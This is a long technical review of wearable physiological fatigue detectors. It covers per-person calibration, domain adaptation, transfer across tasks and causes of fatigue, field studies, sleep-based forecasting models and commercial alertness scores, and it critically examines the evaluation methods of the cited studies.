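If a device can record the new user for a while, it can express each feature relative to that person's own average μ and standard deviation σ:

z = (x − μ) / σ

This corrects differences in resting level, like the one between the invented drivers Anna and Ben, so that one threshold can work for both.

This depends on which recording the average comes from. Researchers with a finished dataset can use the whole recording, but that includes data a device wouldn't have yet during the drive. Suppose Ben, whose heart rate is 75 when alert and 71 when sleepy, drives for two hours and is alert in the first and sleepy in the second. His average over the whole drive is 73, so his alert windows are 2 beats above it and his sleepy ones 2 below. A threshold at the average separates them perfectly. But a device couldn't calculate that average at the end of the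 first hour, because it has recorded only heart rates around 75.

The whole-recording average also works only because Ben was both alert and sleepy during the recording. On a day when he stayed alert throughout, his average would be 75, and the same threshold would trigger false alarms on about half of his windows. On a day when he was sleepy from the start, the threshold would miss sleepiness in about half of his windows.

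Using future data doesn't guarantee an improvement, either. Kamrud and colleagues converted features to ones and zeros using medians from each driver's full recording, but this didn't help on new drivers. The method's inventors had reported improvements on three emotion datasets, also on people left out of training, so its value seems to depend on the data.

In *Synheart Capacity*, a company preprint about stress and mental effort, Debele, Ademtew and Goytom (2026) standardised heart features from 21 people doing office tasks, using each person's own average. When the model was tested on each person after training on the others (leave-one-subject-out, or LOSO), balanced accuracy was 70.0% for stress and 72.2% for effort. According to the paper, the averages came from the training data. But the person left out has no training data, so it is unclear what average the researchers used for them.

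A realistic version uses only past recordings, such as the first ten minutes of a shift or the same person's previous rested days. Previous days are safer, because someone may arrive tired or ill. Continually updating the average during the shift can hide the change the device is supposed to detect. If heart rate falls steadily by 1 beat per minute each hour, the average of the last 30 minutes is at most about a quarter of a beat per minute above the current value.

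### Domain adaptation without labels

Standardising rescales each feature separately. Domain adaptation can go further by adjusting the network so that its internal features for the new person resemble those of the training group. *Calibration-Free EEG-based Driver Drowsiness Detection with Online Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) compares several methods that do this while the detector runs. Each method starts from the same EEGNet network, trained on other drivers.

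One common technique changes the network's normalisation layers. These layers normally use averages from the training data, and the adapted network replaces them with averages from the new driver's incoming windows. A method called Tent also adjusts the network to make its outputs more confident, by minimising their entropy:

H = −Σ p ln p

An output of 60% fatigued and 40% alert has an entropy of 0.67, while 90% and 10% gives 0.33. Tent lowers entropy by pushing uncertain outputs towards one side, with no check on whether that side is correct. If a model is usually wrong about Carla, Tent could make it more confident in its wrong outputs.

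These methods do not use future data, but the order of events can still cause errors. For example, a driver may be alert for the whole first hour. If the network recentres on those windows as if they were a typical mix of alert and fatigued states, it will start to classify some of them as fatigued. Several methods reduce this risk by keeping a memory of earlier windows instead of relying only on the latest.

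Ideally, adaptation would match the new person's alert windows to other people's alert windows, and fatigued windows to fatigued ones. Kamrud's "shift to median" transformation does exactly this. For a window x from person p with label y, it calculates:

x′ = x + C_y − c_{p,y}

C_y is the median for that label across everyone, and c_{p,y} is the person's own median for that label. Suppose the group's median heart rate is 65 when alert and 61 when sleepy, while Carla's is 65 when alert and 69 when sleepy. The transformation leaves her alert windows unchanged and lowers her sleepy ones by 8, so both her medians match the group's.

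But if the device records a heart rate of 67 and Carla's state is unknown, there is no way to choose between the two shifts. Assuming she is alert leaves the value at 67, close to the alert median, while assuming she is sleepy changes it to 59, close to the sleepy median. Either assumption produces data that appear to confirm it. The transformation raised accuracy in Kamrud's experiment only because the researchers had supplied the correct states.

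Shifting all of a person's windows by the same amount requires no labels. This would be enough for Ben, whose alert and sleepy medians are both 10 beats above the group's, but it can't correct Carla's reversed response.

Cui and colleagues used unlabelled signals to solve a different problem, in which the new user has a smartwatch but the best training data include EEG. Their system learns from laboratory datasets how EEG relates to signals that a watch also records, such as heart rate and movement, then estimates the missing EEG for watch wearers. They report better fatigue detection with the estimates than without. The estimates can help the model use the watch signals better, but they contain no new measurement of the wearer's brain. Two wearers with the same watch signals will get the same estimated EEG even if their brain activity differs.

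### Fine-tuning with labelled windows

The most demanding remedy is to retrain the detector on labelled data from the new user. Song and colleagues tested this with their eye-tracking and ECG network for air traffic controllers. They trained it on all but one person, fine-tuned it on some of the remaining person's windows, and tested it on that person's other windows.

The last column of this table shows the share of test windows that overlap with at least one calibration window, calculated from the study's design. Each window overlaps with up to four others. If calibration uses a random fraction r of the windows, the share is 1 − (1 − r)⁴.

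| Windows used for calibration | Mean accuracy | Mean recall | Median recall | Mean AUC | Test windows overlapping with calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 71.0% | 23.0% | 0.7% | 0.60 | 0% |
| 5% | 73.9% | 23.9% | 2.6% | 0.55 | 19% |
| 10% | 80.8% | 28.0% | 5.6% | 0.62 | 34% |
| 20% | 84.1% | 36.0% | 18.1% | 0.63 | 59% |
| 30% | 85.0% | 40.3% | 28.2% | 0.64 | 76% |
| 40% | 85.8% | 43.5% | 36.9% | 0.65 | 87% |

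Song and colleagues warn that these gains may be overstated because of the overlap. The overlap grows with the calibration share, so the curve could rise even if the network learned nothing lasting about the person.

Accuracy improved by 15 points between the 0% and 40% settings, but the AUC rose only from 0.60 to 0.65, so the network was barely better at ranking a person's fatigued windows above their alert ones. Some controllers had windows of only one class. For a controller who was alert throughout, a few labelled windows are enough to teach the network to output "alert" every time, which raises accuracy to 100% without improving the detection of fatigue. At the 30% setting, median accuracy was 98% but median recall was only 28%. Much of the gain in accuracy may therefore come from learning how often each person was fatigued that day, which would not help on a day when that changed.

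Fine-tuning also worked much better for some controllers than for others. At 30%, recall for the middle half of the controllers spanned 76 percentage points. Fine-tuning did not make up for a missing input either. Without RMSSD, the calibrated network's accuracy fell from 85% to 67% and its AUC fell to 0.50.

### A fair test of calibration

A fair test would calibrate the detector on one day and evaluate it on another. On the first day, the developer would record the user while rested and, if the method requires it, while fatigued. They would then freeze the model, the alarm threshold and the rule for updating the baseline. On a later day, the detector would process a full work session, using only the data available at each moment. The test would include the borderline windows that researchers often discard.

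To show what the labelled data add, the developer should score the original model, a version with only a rested baseline, and the fully fine-tuned version on the same later session. Fine-tuning another copy on an equal amount of data from a different person would show whether the benefit comes from the user's own data or just from more training.

Song and colleagues did not run such a test. They recommend using an earlier stretch of recording or a separate scenario instead, which would remove the overlap but would not necessarily test the detector on a later day. SEED-VIG can't support a later-day test, because at most two of its drivers have more than one recording.

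For one dataset, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned seizure detectors on a patient's first recorded seizure and tested them on that patient's later ones. A fatigue study could similarly fine-tune a detector on a worker's first night shift and test it on that worker's later night shifts.

### What calibration costs

The amount of signal needed may be small. Song's controllers contributed an average of 228 windows each, so the 30% setting used about 69, which would take less than two and a half minutes to record consecutively. Getting the person fatigued and confirming it is harder. Keeping each controller at a 300-person control centre awake for a night would take 300 supervised nights, plus time for recovery. Drivers would also need a simulator or a closed road.

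Waiting for fatigue to occur naturally is easier but slow. In the data that Pan and colleagues collected from controllers, fewer than 6% of the labelled windows were marked as fatigue. A new user could work for weeks before providing enough examples, and the detector would be least reliable during that time.

A rested baseline is much easier to collect than labelled fatigue data. For heart rate, it may provide most of the benefit, because most of the differences between Chua's sleep-deprived men were already present at rest. It makes sense to try a baseline from several rested days first. Collecting labelled fatigue data is impractical for a rental-car driver but easier to justify for workers who will use the device for years, especially if the baseline alone leaves too many missed cases.

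The two kinds of calibration may also need different schedules. Illness, alcohol and a new sensor position can shift a baseline within a day, so a device would have to update it often. People's responses to lost sleep were fairly stable over months in the experiments by Chua and Dennis, so a recording of a fatigued person might stay useful for longer. Song and colleagues recommend periodic recalibration for controllers, but their study used a single session, so they couldn't determine how often it would be necessary.

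## Does a detector carry over to another task or kind of fatigue?

A leave-one-subject-out (LOSO) test evaluates a detector on a new person but keeps the task, device and laboratory the same. In the SEED-VIG driving data, for example, each held-out driver used the same simulator and electrodes as the training drivers, and the labels came from the same eye-closure rule. A good score therefore doesn't show how the detector would perform on a different task, with a different sensor or with another cause of fatigue.

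Researchers need other tests to check whether a detector carries over. In a leave-one-task-out test, they train a model on all tasks but one and test it on the one left out. In a cross-dataset test, they train on one set of recordings and test on another, which usually changes the people, task, equipment and labels at once. Such tests are uncommon. *A Survey of Machine Learning for Estimating Workload* (2024) covers a related problem, estimating how much a task demands of a person. It notes that many researchers used leave-one-subject-out tests but few checked whether their models worked across tasks.

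### From sleep loss to a monotonous drive

Kralikova and colleagues tested two heartbeat-based fatigue detectors on a different dataset from the one used to train them. They trained both on DROZY, a public dataset of 14 young adults who took three ten-minute reaction tests during an experiment that kept them awake for about 28–30 hours. They then applied the detectors to recordings of 20 other people, who had steered a virtual bus along an almost featureless desert road for an hour after lunch. They did not retrain the detectors or adjust their thresholds for the new recordings.

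Both detectors are neural networks. The "feature network" receives six numbers for each two-minute window: average heart rate, average beat interval and four measures of variability, including RMSSD. The "sequence network" receives 64 successive beat intervals (about a minute of heartbeats) and nine summary statistics. The researchers combined the outputs for each recording into a single classification. They tested the networks on DROZY in five rounds, each on people left out of that round's training.

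| Network and data | Sleepy recordings detected | Alert recordings correct | Accuracy | Accuracy of always answering "sleepy" | Balanced accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature network, DROZY | 8 of 15 | 7 of 10 | 60% | 60% | 62% | 0.59 |
| Sequence network, DROZY | 11 of 15 | 6 of 10 | 68% | 60% | 67% | 0.75 |
| Feature network, desert drive | 9 of 16 | 3 of 4 | 60% | 80% | 66% | 0.77 |
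| Sequence network, desert drive | 12 of 16 | 1 of 4 | 65% | 80% | 50% | 0.75 |

Earlier papers had reported accuracies above 98% on DROZY. The 30-point gap is similar to the drop in accuracy on new people in other datasets, so shuffled windows may explain much of it. However, the earlier studies also defined their classes differently, and some scored short windows instead of whole recordings. The new scores are also imprecise. For 17 correct out of 25, the 95% confidence interval is about 48% to 83%, and the real uncertainty is greater because some people contributed more than one recording.

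On the desert drive, both networks did worse than a device that always outputs "sleepy". Their accuracy was about the same as on DROZY, but that doesn't show that they transferred well. The feature network had only matched the majority-class baseline on DROZY, so its accuracy had little room to fall.

The AUCs look better, but they depend on just four alert people. Pairing each of the 16 sleepy people with each alert person gives 64 pairs, of which the feature network ranked 49 correctly and the sequence network 48. A different output for one alert person could change the ranking of up to 16 pairs and shift the AUC by up to 0.25. The sequence network ranked people fairly well, but its balanced accuracy was only 50% because the threshold from DROZY didn't suit the new recordings. With that threshold, the network classified 15 of the 20 people as sleepy. Choosing a better threshold would require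 labelled recordings from the new setting.

The results also depend on the definition of "sleepy". For training, the researchers used only the two ends of the Karolinska scale. For the desert drive, they counted ratings of 4 or higher on the seven-level Stanford scale as sleepy, and 10 of the 16 "sleepy" drivers gave a 4. Moving the cutoff to 5 leaves the feature network's accuracy at 60% but lowers the sequence network's to 45%. Each classification covered the whole hour, but drivers gave their rating at the end, so the label may not fit those who became sleepy late.

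That mismatch can't explain why neither network's output changed significantly during the drive, even though all 20 drivers became sleepier. The change in output from the first ten minutes to the last was also almost unrelated to how much sleepier each driver felt, with correlations of −0.03 for the feature network and 0.11 for the sequence network.

One possible reason is that the sequence network was responding to lasting differences between people's heartbeats, which are much larger than the effect of sleepiness. For 19 of the 20 drivers, its classification was the same for at least 80% of the drive. The two networks also classified 7 of the 20 drivers differently, although both used the same heartbeats. For one driver, the feature network classified every window as sleepy, while the sequence network did so for about 1% of its windows.

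Kralikova and colleagues caution against concluding that a detector trained on sleep loss can't detect sleepiness from monotony, because the datasets differ in many other ways. DROZY's participants were mostly women with an average age of 23, while the desert drivers were mostly men with an average age of 29. The sleepiness scales, recording lengths and amplifiers also differed. Recording the same 20 desert drivers with the same equipment after a night without sleep would remove most of these differences and make it easier to isolate the effect of the cause of sleepiness.

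The change of equipment was probably a minor factor. The ECG samples were about 2 milliseconds apart in DROZY (512 per second) and 4 milliseconds apart in the desert drive (256 per second), and both gaps are small compared with a typical RMSSD of 30–50 milliseconds. Switching from a chest ECG to a wrist sensor would be a bigger change, because the two can agree less well during physical activity and some kinds of mental stress. A network trained on ECG might therefore work on a watch while the wearer sits still but fail when they move.

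### Different causes, different signals

Comparing the signals directly can show whether transfer between causes of fatigue is plausible at all. Wang, Ayas and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Generalizable Drowsiness Monitoring with Physiological Sensors*, analysed four datasets in which people became fatigued or drowsy for different reasons:

- **Exercise:** 12 people, recorded for two minutes immediately before and after physical exercise.
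- **Monotony:** 27 drivers who supervised a partly automated car for up to an hour and a half, while observers judged their drowsiness from video of their faces.
- **Short sleep:** 63 drivers who had slept less than six hours and then spent an hour in an automated car, rating themselves on the Karolinska scale.
- **Mental work:** 42 drivers who did memory, arithmetic and visual search tasks during two and a half hours of automated driving, also with Karolinska ratings.

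The team fitted a logistic regression to each dataset, and a fifth to all the data together, to estimate how the odds of a "drowsy" or "fatigued" label change with each signal. The table shows whether higher or lower values of each signal went with drowsiness or fatigue. A dash means the final regression did not include that signal.

| Signal | Exercise | Monotony | Short sleep | Mental work | All four together |
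|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | Higher | Higher | Probably lower | – | Higher |
| Breathing rate | Higher | Lower | – | – | – |
| Lowest skin conductance | Higher | Lower | – | – | Lower |
| Breathing depth | – | Higher | – | – | Lower |
| RMSSD | – | – | – | Higher | Lower |

Breathing rate shows the difficulty most clearly. Each extra breath per minute raised the odds of a "fatigued" label by about 60% in the exercise data (e^0.46 ≈ 1.6) but lowered the odds of a "drowsy" label by about 14% in the monotony data (e^−0.15 ≈ 0.86). A detector trained on the exercise data would therefore assign a lower probability of fatigue as a bored driver's breathing slowed.

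The heart rate result for short sleep is uncertain because the paper appears to contain a misprint. It gives an estimate of 0.06 with a confidence interval from −0.11 to −0.01, which doesn't contain the estimate. The middle of the interval is −0.06, so the estimate is probably missing a minus sign. If so, a lower heart rate went with sleepiness in these drivers, as in the eleven sleep-deprived drivers described earlier.

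Wang and colleagues conclude that four changes are reliable signs of drowsiness whatever its cause: a higher heart rate, a steadier heartbeat, shallower breathing and lower skin conductance. This seems too strong, because all four come from the combined regression and the results of the separate regressions contradict most of them. Heartbeat variability (RMSSD) and breathing depth each appeared in one separate regression, with the opposite sign. Only heart rate had the same sign in two of the separate regressions, probably for different reasons. Two minutes after exercise, the heart is still recovering from the effort, unlike the heart of someone who has been sitting in a car.

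Differences between devices may also have distorted the combined regression. The coefficient for skin conductance is 2.97 in the exercise data and −0.0002 in the monotony data. The first is more than 10,000 times larger in magnitude, which suggests that the two devices recorded on different scales. The researchers resampled all the signals to the same rate but do not describe converting them to the same units. A detector that combines data from several devices needs this conversion, or it may treat a change of sensor as a change in the wearer.

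Each cause of fatigue also appeared in only one dataset, so its effects can't be separated from those of the people, equipment and labels. The opposite signs for breathing rate are plausible, because exercise activates the body and monotony calms it, but the comparison can't prove that the cause of fatigue explains the difference. The team didn't train a detector on one cause and test it on another, so the size of any loss in accuracy is unknown.

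### New movements

A detector of muscle fatigue might carry over more easily, because a tiring muscle's signal shifts towards lower frequencies in many different tasks. How well it carries over seems to depend on how different the new task is.

The easiest test of whether a detector carries over is a new task with a similar movement. In *Estimating perceived fatigue using machine learning and biomechanical features from wearable sensors*, Qirtas, Yasar and colleagues (2025) used muscle and movement sensors to predict Borg ratings of exertion during shoulder rotations against different levels of resistance. In leave-one-task-out tests, the models still performed well on unseen tasks for inward rotation. But each combination of movement and resistance counted as a separate task, so an "unseen" task could be a familiar rotation with a different load.

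In *Estimating Human Muscular Fatigue in Dynamic Collaborative Robotic Tasks with Learning-Based Models*, Kiki, Niaz and colleagues (2026) changed the direction of movement. Ten young adults moved a robot's handle from side to side until their arm muscles tired, while two sensors recorded the muscles' electrical signals. The team trained separate models for each person to estimate how far that person had progressed towards fatigue, from 0% at the start to 100% when they stopped.

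The best model, a convolutional network, had a typical error of 20.8 percentage points, compared with 26.9 for linear regression. If progress rises evenly from 0% to 100%, always answering 50% gives a typical error of about 28.9 points (100/√12). Compared with that constant answer, the network reduced the error by just over a quarter and linear regression by only about 7%.

The researchers then tested the models on up-and-down and circular movements and described all of them except linear regression as robust. For the up-and-down task, they recorded a different pair of muscles. The models other than the network used muscle measurements expressed relative to the first cycle of the movement, which removes some differences between tasks and may have helped. Only one participant did the new tasks, so the result shows that a personal model can transfer for one person but doesn't show that this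 is likely for others.

*Hierarchical Modeling of Perceived Fatigue in Upper Limb Cross Tasks* (2026) reports a harder test on two public datasets of arm movements. The researchers started with models for a single task, then made the training and test data increasingly different, ending with models trained on one family of tasks and tested on another. Within a task, the models explained up to 69% of the variation in fatigue ratings (an R² of 0.69). Between families, R² was negative, meaning the models' predictions were worse than always predicting the average rating.

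A few labelled examples from the new family made R² positive for every combination of families. This is like calibrating a detector to a person, except that it is calibrated to a task, and it takes similar effort. A factory that introduced a new job would have to collect fatigue ratings from workers doing it before relying on the detector.

The models built for one task relied mainly on movement, while those built for several tasks relied more on the muscles' electrical activity. This makes sense, because the path of a tired arm depends on the job, but muscle signals slow because of the muscle's chemistry. Movement sensors may therefore be enough for a worker who repeats one action all day. A device for varied work is more likely to need muscle sensors as well.

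### From the simulator to the control tower

For air traffic controllers, a realistic change of task is moving from simulator training to live traffic. *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control* (Aich, El Aoufi and Moussa, 2026) used the same model of Garmin watch to record 38 controllers before and after a live shift and 13 trainees before and after simulator sessions. The watch provided heart rate, RMSSD, breathing rate, blood oxygen and a stress score.

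The researchers trained five conventional models to distinguish readings taken before a session from those taken after it. They trained each model on one group, either controllers or trainees, and tested it on the other without retraining. They counted a transfer as successful if the model's outputs differed significantly between the two times. Only one of the ten transfers succeeded, a logistic regression trained on controllers and tested on trainees (p = 0.048). That result may have been chance, because the same type of model had failed on new controllers in a leave-one-subject-out (LOSO) test (p = 0.82). Most of the models had also done poorly on new controllers, so the change of setting can't fully explain the failures.

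The team's own index worked in both directions. It needs no labels, because the researchers decided in advance what each signal should mean: a higher heart rate, breathing rate or stress score raises the index, while higher RMSSD or blood oxygen lowers it. The index first converts each reading x to a score between 0 and 1, using the 5th and 95th percentiles of the group's readings:

r = (x − p₅) / (p₉₅ − p₅)

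If those percentiles were 60 and 100 beats per minute, a heart rate of 80 would score 0.5. Scores for RMSSD and blood oxygen run the other way, as 1 − r. Signals that vary more across the recordings get more weight. The final index compares the distance of the weighted scores from the best possible case (all 0) and the worst (all 1):

R = d_best / (d_best + d_worst)

The index changed significantly in both the controllers (p = 0.031) and the trainees (p = 0.022) when its weights came from the other group. The changes were still significant when the percentiles also came from the other group. The index may have transferred better because its directions were fixed in advance, which leaves a model less opportunity to learn quirks of a small dataset.

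However, the index fell after work. The controllers' average heart rate dropped from 83.8 to 80.9 beats per minute over a shift, and their RMSSD tended to rise. Aich and colleagues had designed the index as a risk score, but they expected it to fall during quiet, monotonous work as controllers became less aroused. An alarm that sounded when the index was high would therefore be more likely to sound before such a shift than after it.

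The fall also doesn't show that anyone was fatigued. The researchers acknowledge that time of day, getting used to the measurements or relief at the end of a shift could explain it. Reaction times did not change significantly in either group. Among the trainees, a higher index was associated with slower reactions (a correlation of 0.63) and greater sleepiness (0.54), so a falling index could mean they had become more alert. Among the controllers, the index and reaction time were unrelated. The physical change over a work session carried over from one group to the other, but its connection to fatigue is uncertain.

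### One detector or several?

A general detector would be more practical than a separate one for each kind of fatigue. People do not know in advance which kind they will have, and a builder on a night shift may be physically exhausted and sleepy at once. Someone deciding whether a driver should stop may also care more about slow reactions than about their cause. Combining data from different tasks would also help with small samples, since separate detectors would split the few participants among several models.

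There is some evidence that one model can cover a range of related tasks. Qirtas, Sica and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing perceived fatigue estimation across diverse upper limb tasks*, trained a single model on 66 people doing 14 arm tasks, some that involved moving and some that involved holding still. With five sensors, its average error on new people was 2.35 points on the 6–20 Borg scale, compared with 3.12 for always predicting the average rating. With only two movement sensors, on the shoulder and upper arm, the error was 2.53.

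These improvements are modest. The study shows that a developer can build one detector for many tasks, but the training data included all 14, so it doesn't show that the detector would work on a new one. All the tasks also involved the same kind of fatigue in the same part of the body.

Separate detectors make the most sense when different kinds of fatigue change the same signal in opposite directions. For example, breathing rate may rise with physical fatigue and fall with drowsiness from boredom. This can also happen within a single job. An air traffic controller can lose concentration when there is too little traffic or too much. Aich and colleagues expect the body to become less active when there is too little and more active when there is too much, so an index that treats only high activity as risky would miss the effect of too little traffic.

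The team tried treating any large departure from normal as a warning, scoring each signal by its distance from the group's median in either direction. The index then no longer changed significantly after a session for controllers (p = 0.86) or trainees (p = 0.39). They suggest measuring departures from an ideal range for each person or group instead, and using workload information to decide whether a controller has too little or too much to do. They couldn't test this because they had no recordings from very busy shifts.

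Information about the task could also help a wearable handle other kinds of fatigue. If a movement sensor shows that someone has just climbed a ladder, the software could ignore a rise in heart rate that would be unusual in a seated driver. One device could then score muscle fatigue, sleepiness and mental fatigue separately, with different training data for each. This seems more realistic than a universal score, but it still requires labels that distinguish the three states, and the common questionnaires do that poorly.

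A leave-one-cause-out test would be the best way to settle the question. Researchers would record the same people with the same device after a night without sleep, during a monotonous task and during hard mental work, with rested control sessions at the same times of day. They would train a detector on two of the causes and test it on the third, using people who were not in the training data. If it did nearly as well as a detector trained on the third cause, a general device would be feasible. If it ranked fatigued people below alert ones, with an AUC under 0.5, the signals would be changing in the opposite direction from the training causes, and adding more people recorded under those same two causes would not fix the problem.

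## How well do detectors work in daily life and on the job?

Researchers have tested few fatigue detectors outside the laboratory, and the highest field accuracies come from tests that overstate how well a detector works. Of the 59 studies in the 2021 review by Adão Martins and colleagues, 54 took place in laboratories. Only three of the other five lasted a week or more, and none of those three reported what had tired the participants.

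One of the three studies followed six people for six weeks and reported 82.9% accuracy. Another followed six people for 30 days and reported 94.3%, but its labels came from a measure of HRV, and its model's inputs included the ECG, which contains the same information. The third recorded EEG from 29 people for a week and used the participants' own Karolinska ratings as labels. Its model detected 89% of drowsy cases but also classified 55% of alert cases as drowsy (45% specificity).

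Most testing still takes place in laboratories. Mendes, Terradillos and colleagues (2026), in *Wearable Technologies in Occupational Safety and Health*, reviewed 60 studies of workplace wearables of all kinds, including posture sensors and exoskeletons, and found that most relied on controlled or short-term tests. *Real-Time Physiological Fatigue Prediction for Human–Robot Collaborative Manufacturing Using Wearable Sensor Fusion* (September 2026) reports that most studies combining several sensors still use healthy young volunteers in laboratories. Its own system has processed only simulated sensor data. Road experiments such as the 86-driver study are more realistic, but researchers still plan the drives and interrupt them with sleepiness ratings.

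### Results from workplaces and everyday life

*Deep Learning-Based Fatigue Monitoring in Natural Environments* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested a chest-worn ECG sensor on 12 students and staff of a sports faculty over 14 days. Three times a day, at about 8 a.m., noon and 6 p.m., the participants rested for 15 minutes, rated their fatigue on the Borg scale and recorded their heartbeat for ten minutes. A neural network classified 30-second segments of the recordings as "normal", "slight fatigue" or "fatigued" with 83.3% accuracy. Always choosing the most common class would have given about 36%.

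The participants went about their normal lives, but they avoided caffeine and alcohol, slept enough and sat still before each recording. The result is therefore little evidence of how well the network would detect fatigue while someone is training or working. The team also split the windows at random between training and test sets, although a full recording produced 20 windows with the same label. The network could have scored well by recognising the recording rather than detecting fatigue.

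Holding out whole recordings is a stricter test. *Machine-Learning-Based Fatigue Trend Analysis on IMU Wearable Sensor Data* (Keränen, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) used this test on data from a construction site in Helsinki. Five workers wore a suit with movement sensors while carrying bricks and bags of cement back and forth for 30 to 60 minutes. They rated their effort from 1 to 5 at the beginning, middle and end. The researchers drew straight lines between these ratings to give every 12-minute window a target value. The model's average error was 0.37 points.

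The team tested the model on each of eight recordings after training it on the other seven. Three workers had contributed two recordings each, so in six of the eight tests the training data included another recording from the same worker. The straight-line targets are another weakness, because a model might match them just by tracking elapsed time.

The design expresses each feature relative to the first two windows of the session, which a real device could also do because it requires no future data. A single sensor at the pelvis gave an error of 0.47, so a worker might not need to wear the whole suit.

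*Early detection of physical fatigue in industry using wearable sensors* (Albarrán Morillo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studied 43 people, all but one of them women, who packed medicines by hand at a company in Colombia. The workers wore a smartwatch that recorded pulse, skin conductance, skin temperature and movement for 20 minutes before and 20 minutes after their break. No worker's data appeared in both the training and test sets. The best model reached an F1 score of 0.885 from these signals alone. Adding context such as age, experience, shift and the number of items per box raised this to 0.938.

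However, these workers' fatigue labels came from a formula, not from asking them how tired they were. The formula was based on an earlier experiment in which volunteers pushed, pulled and lifted loads and rated their exertion every minute. It compares a worker's watch readings with the volunteers' readings when they were fatigued and when they were not. The classifier had to predict the formula's output from the same watch readings. Even a perfect score would show only that the classifier had reproduced the formula, which might be inaccurate for someone who sits at a packing table. The gain from adding context is doubtful for the same reason.

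To support the formula, the researchers report that its combination of pulse, skin conductance and temperature was higher late in the shift and under heavier loads, and lower after breaks. But a heavier load also raises a fresh worker's pulse, so the increase under load may not indicate fatigue. Asking workers to rate their fatigue at the end of each 20-minute session would have provided an independent check with little disruption.

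### Forecasting the next day

All of these systems try to detect a person's current fatigue from current signals. A forecast instead predicts fatigue hours ahead, mainly from recent sleep and the time of day. Abe (2025), in *Forecasting psychomotor vigilance test performance from facial videos*, explains that knowing in advance when someone's attention is likely to lapse gives a manager time to arrange a nap, extra sleep or a well-timed coffee. But a forecast made in the morning cannot account for an unusually dull road or a headache that starts at noon.

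Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the feasibility of modeling next-day fatigue and sleepiness*, tested forecasts in people's homes. They collected 3,062 nights of data from 134 people: 38 who were healthy, 30 with Parkinson's or Huntington's disease, and 66 with an inflammatory disease such as rheumatoid arthritis. Participants took turns using three sleep trackers: a sensor under the mattress, a monitor called ZKONE and a headband. They rated their physical and mental fatigue four times a day, and the researchers used each day's highest rating. A day counted as "high fatigue" if that rating was more than one standard deviation above the average for all participants.

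The team used leave-one-subject-out tests. The table shows the AUC for the best combination of tracker and model in each case, with its 95% confidence interval.

| Group and forecast | Trained on the same group | Trained on all groups |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy: physical fatigue | 0.75 (0.34–0.90) | 0.75 (0.48–0.92) |
| Healthy: mental fatigue | 0.58 (0.31–0.80) | 0.66 (0.40–0.81) |
| Parkinson's or Huntington's: physical fatigue | 0.17 (0.06–0.28) | 0.62 (0.28–0.84) |
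| Parkinson's or Huntington's: sleepiness | 0.50 (0.26–0.73) | 0.54 (0.37–0.86) |
| Inflammatory disease: physical fatigue | 0.51 (0.38–0.64) | 0.59 (0.41–0.75) |

Every interval in the last column includes 0.5, the score expected from guessing. The scores are probably also too high, because the researchers trained 135 models and chose the best ones by their results on the test data.

The AUC of 0.17 means the model usually ranked high-fatigue days below the others. This can happen in a leave-one-subject-out test with few people. When the test leaves out someone who is often fatigued, the remaining training data contain fewer fatigued days, so the model tends to give that person lower scores.

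Zhai and colleagues acknowledge a further problem with using one threshold for everyone. A patient who gives a high rating every day counts as fatigued every day, so a model can succeed by identifying people who are generally tired instead of predicting their worse days. When the team looked for links within individuals, no sleep-tracker measure correlated significantly with fatigue across the whole group after correction for multiple comparisons.

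### From wrist movement to expected alertness

Commercial fatigue forecasts often combine actigraphy, the long-term recording of movement at the wrist, with a biomathematical model. The first step is to find out when the wearer slept. In *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission*, a wrist device stored one activity value per minute, and an algorithm classified each minute as active, resting but awake, or asleep. The researchers corrected less than 2.8% of the classifications by hand.

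The second step is to turn the sleep times into an estimate of alertness. The classic approach, called the two-process model, combines sleep pressure, which builds up during waking and falls during sleep, with the daily rhythm of the body clock. In a common version, sleep pressure S lies between 0 and 1. After t hours awake or asleep, starting from a pressure of S₀, it is:

Awake: S = 1 − (1 − S₀) e^(−t/18.2)

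Asleep: S = S₀ e^(−t/4.2)

Suppose someone wakes at 7 a.m. with a sleep pressure (S) of 0.10. By 11 p.m., after 16 hours awake, it has risen to 0.63. Eight hours of sleep would lower it to 0.09, but four hours would lower it only to 0.24, more than twice as high. The model then subtracts S from a 24-hour wave that represents the body clock. Expected alertness is lowest when the pressure is high and the wave is near its low point, usually in the early morning.

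Errors in the first step carry over to the second. If the person goes to bed at 11 p.m. but lies still and awake until 1 a.m., a wrist device may count all eight hours as sleep. The model would then give a morning pressure of 0.09 instead of 0.16. This makes the wearer seem better rested than they are, which is more dangerous than making them seem more tired.

This simple version also fails to capture the effect of many short nights in a row. With four hours of sleep a night, its daily pattern of sleep pressure barely changes after two or three days, but people's reaction times keep getting worse. *Changes in performance and bio-mathematical model performance predictions* describes three newer models designed to include the effects of long-term sleep restriction. One is based on adenosine, a chemical that builds up in the brain while a person is awake.

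Researchers developed the SAFTE (Sleep, Activity, Fatigue, and Task Effectiveness) model for the US Army and Air Force. It accounts for sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking. According to *Brain Network Changes in Fatigued Drivers*, a wristband called the Readiband applies SAFTE to the last three days of sleep and displays an "effectiveness score". In that study, scores above 90% counted as normal and scores below 70% as high risk, comparable to having a blood alcohol level of 0.08 or being awake for 21 hours.

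Such a model gives the same score to everyone with the same sleep times. Adão Martins and colleagues add that the models do not account for the task. Abe notes that the two-process model often fails to predict how performance changes from one reaction test to the next.

Some models therefore adjust to the wearer's own reaction times. Suppose the average person has 8 lapses on a reaction test after a night awake, and a new user has 18. Part of that difference may be chance, so predicting 18 for the next sleepless night would go too far. In the experiment by Dennis and colleagues, about 69% of the variation between people in a single session reflected lasting differences. With that figure, the best simple prediction for this user is:

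8 + 0.69 × (18 − 8) = 14.9 lapses

More tests would move the prediction closer to the user's own average. The user has to take some of them when short of sleep, because people who perform equally well when rested can differ greatly after a night awake. Heartbeat detectors are hard to calibrate for the same reason.

### Commercial alertness scores

Fatigue Science, which sells the Readiband, says the device is 93% accurate at measuring sleep compared with a sleep laboratory, but this figure doesn't measure how well it detects fatigue. The figure may also be less impressive than it looks. If it is the share of minutes classified correctly, and a wearer is asleep for 90% of the time in bed, a device that always outputs "asleep" would be 90% accurate. The company also cites a US Navy evaluation's description of the device as a "promising alternative to research-grade actigraphy", which is also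 about sleep.

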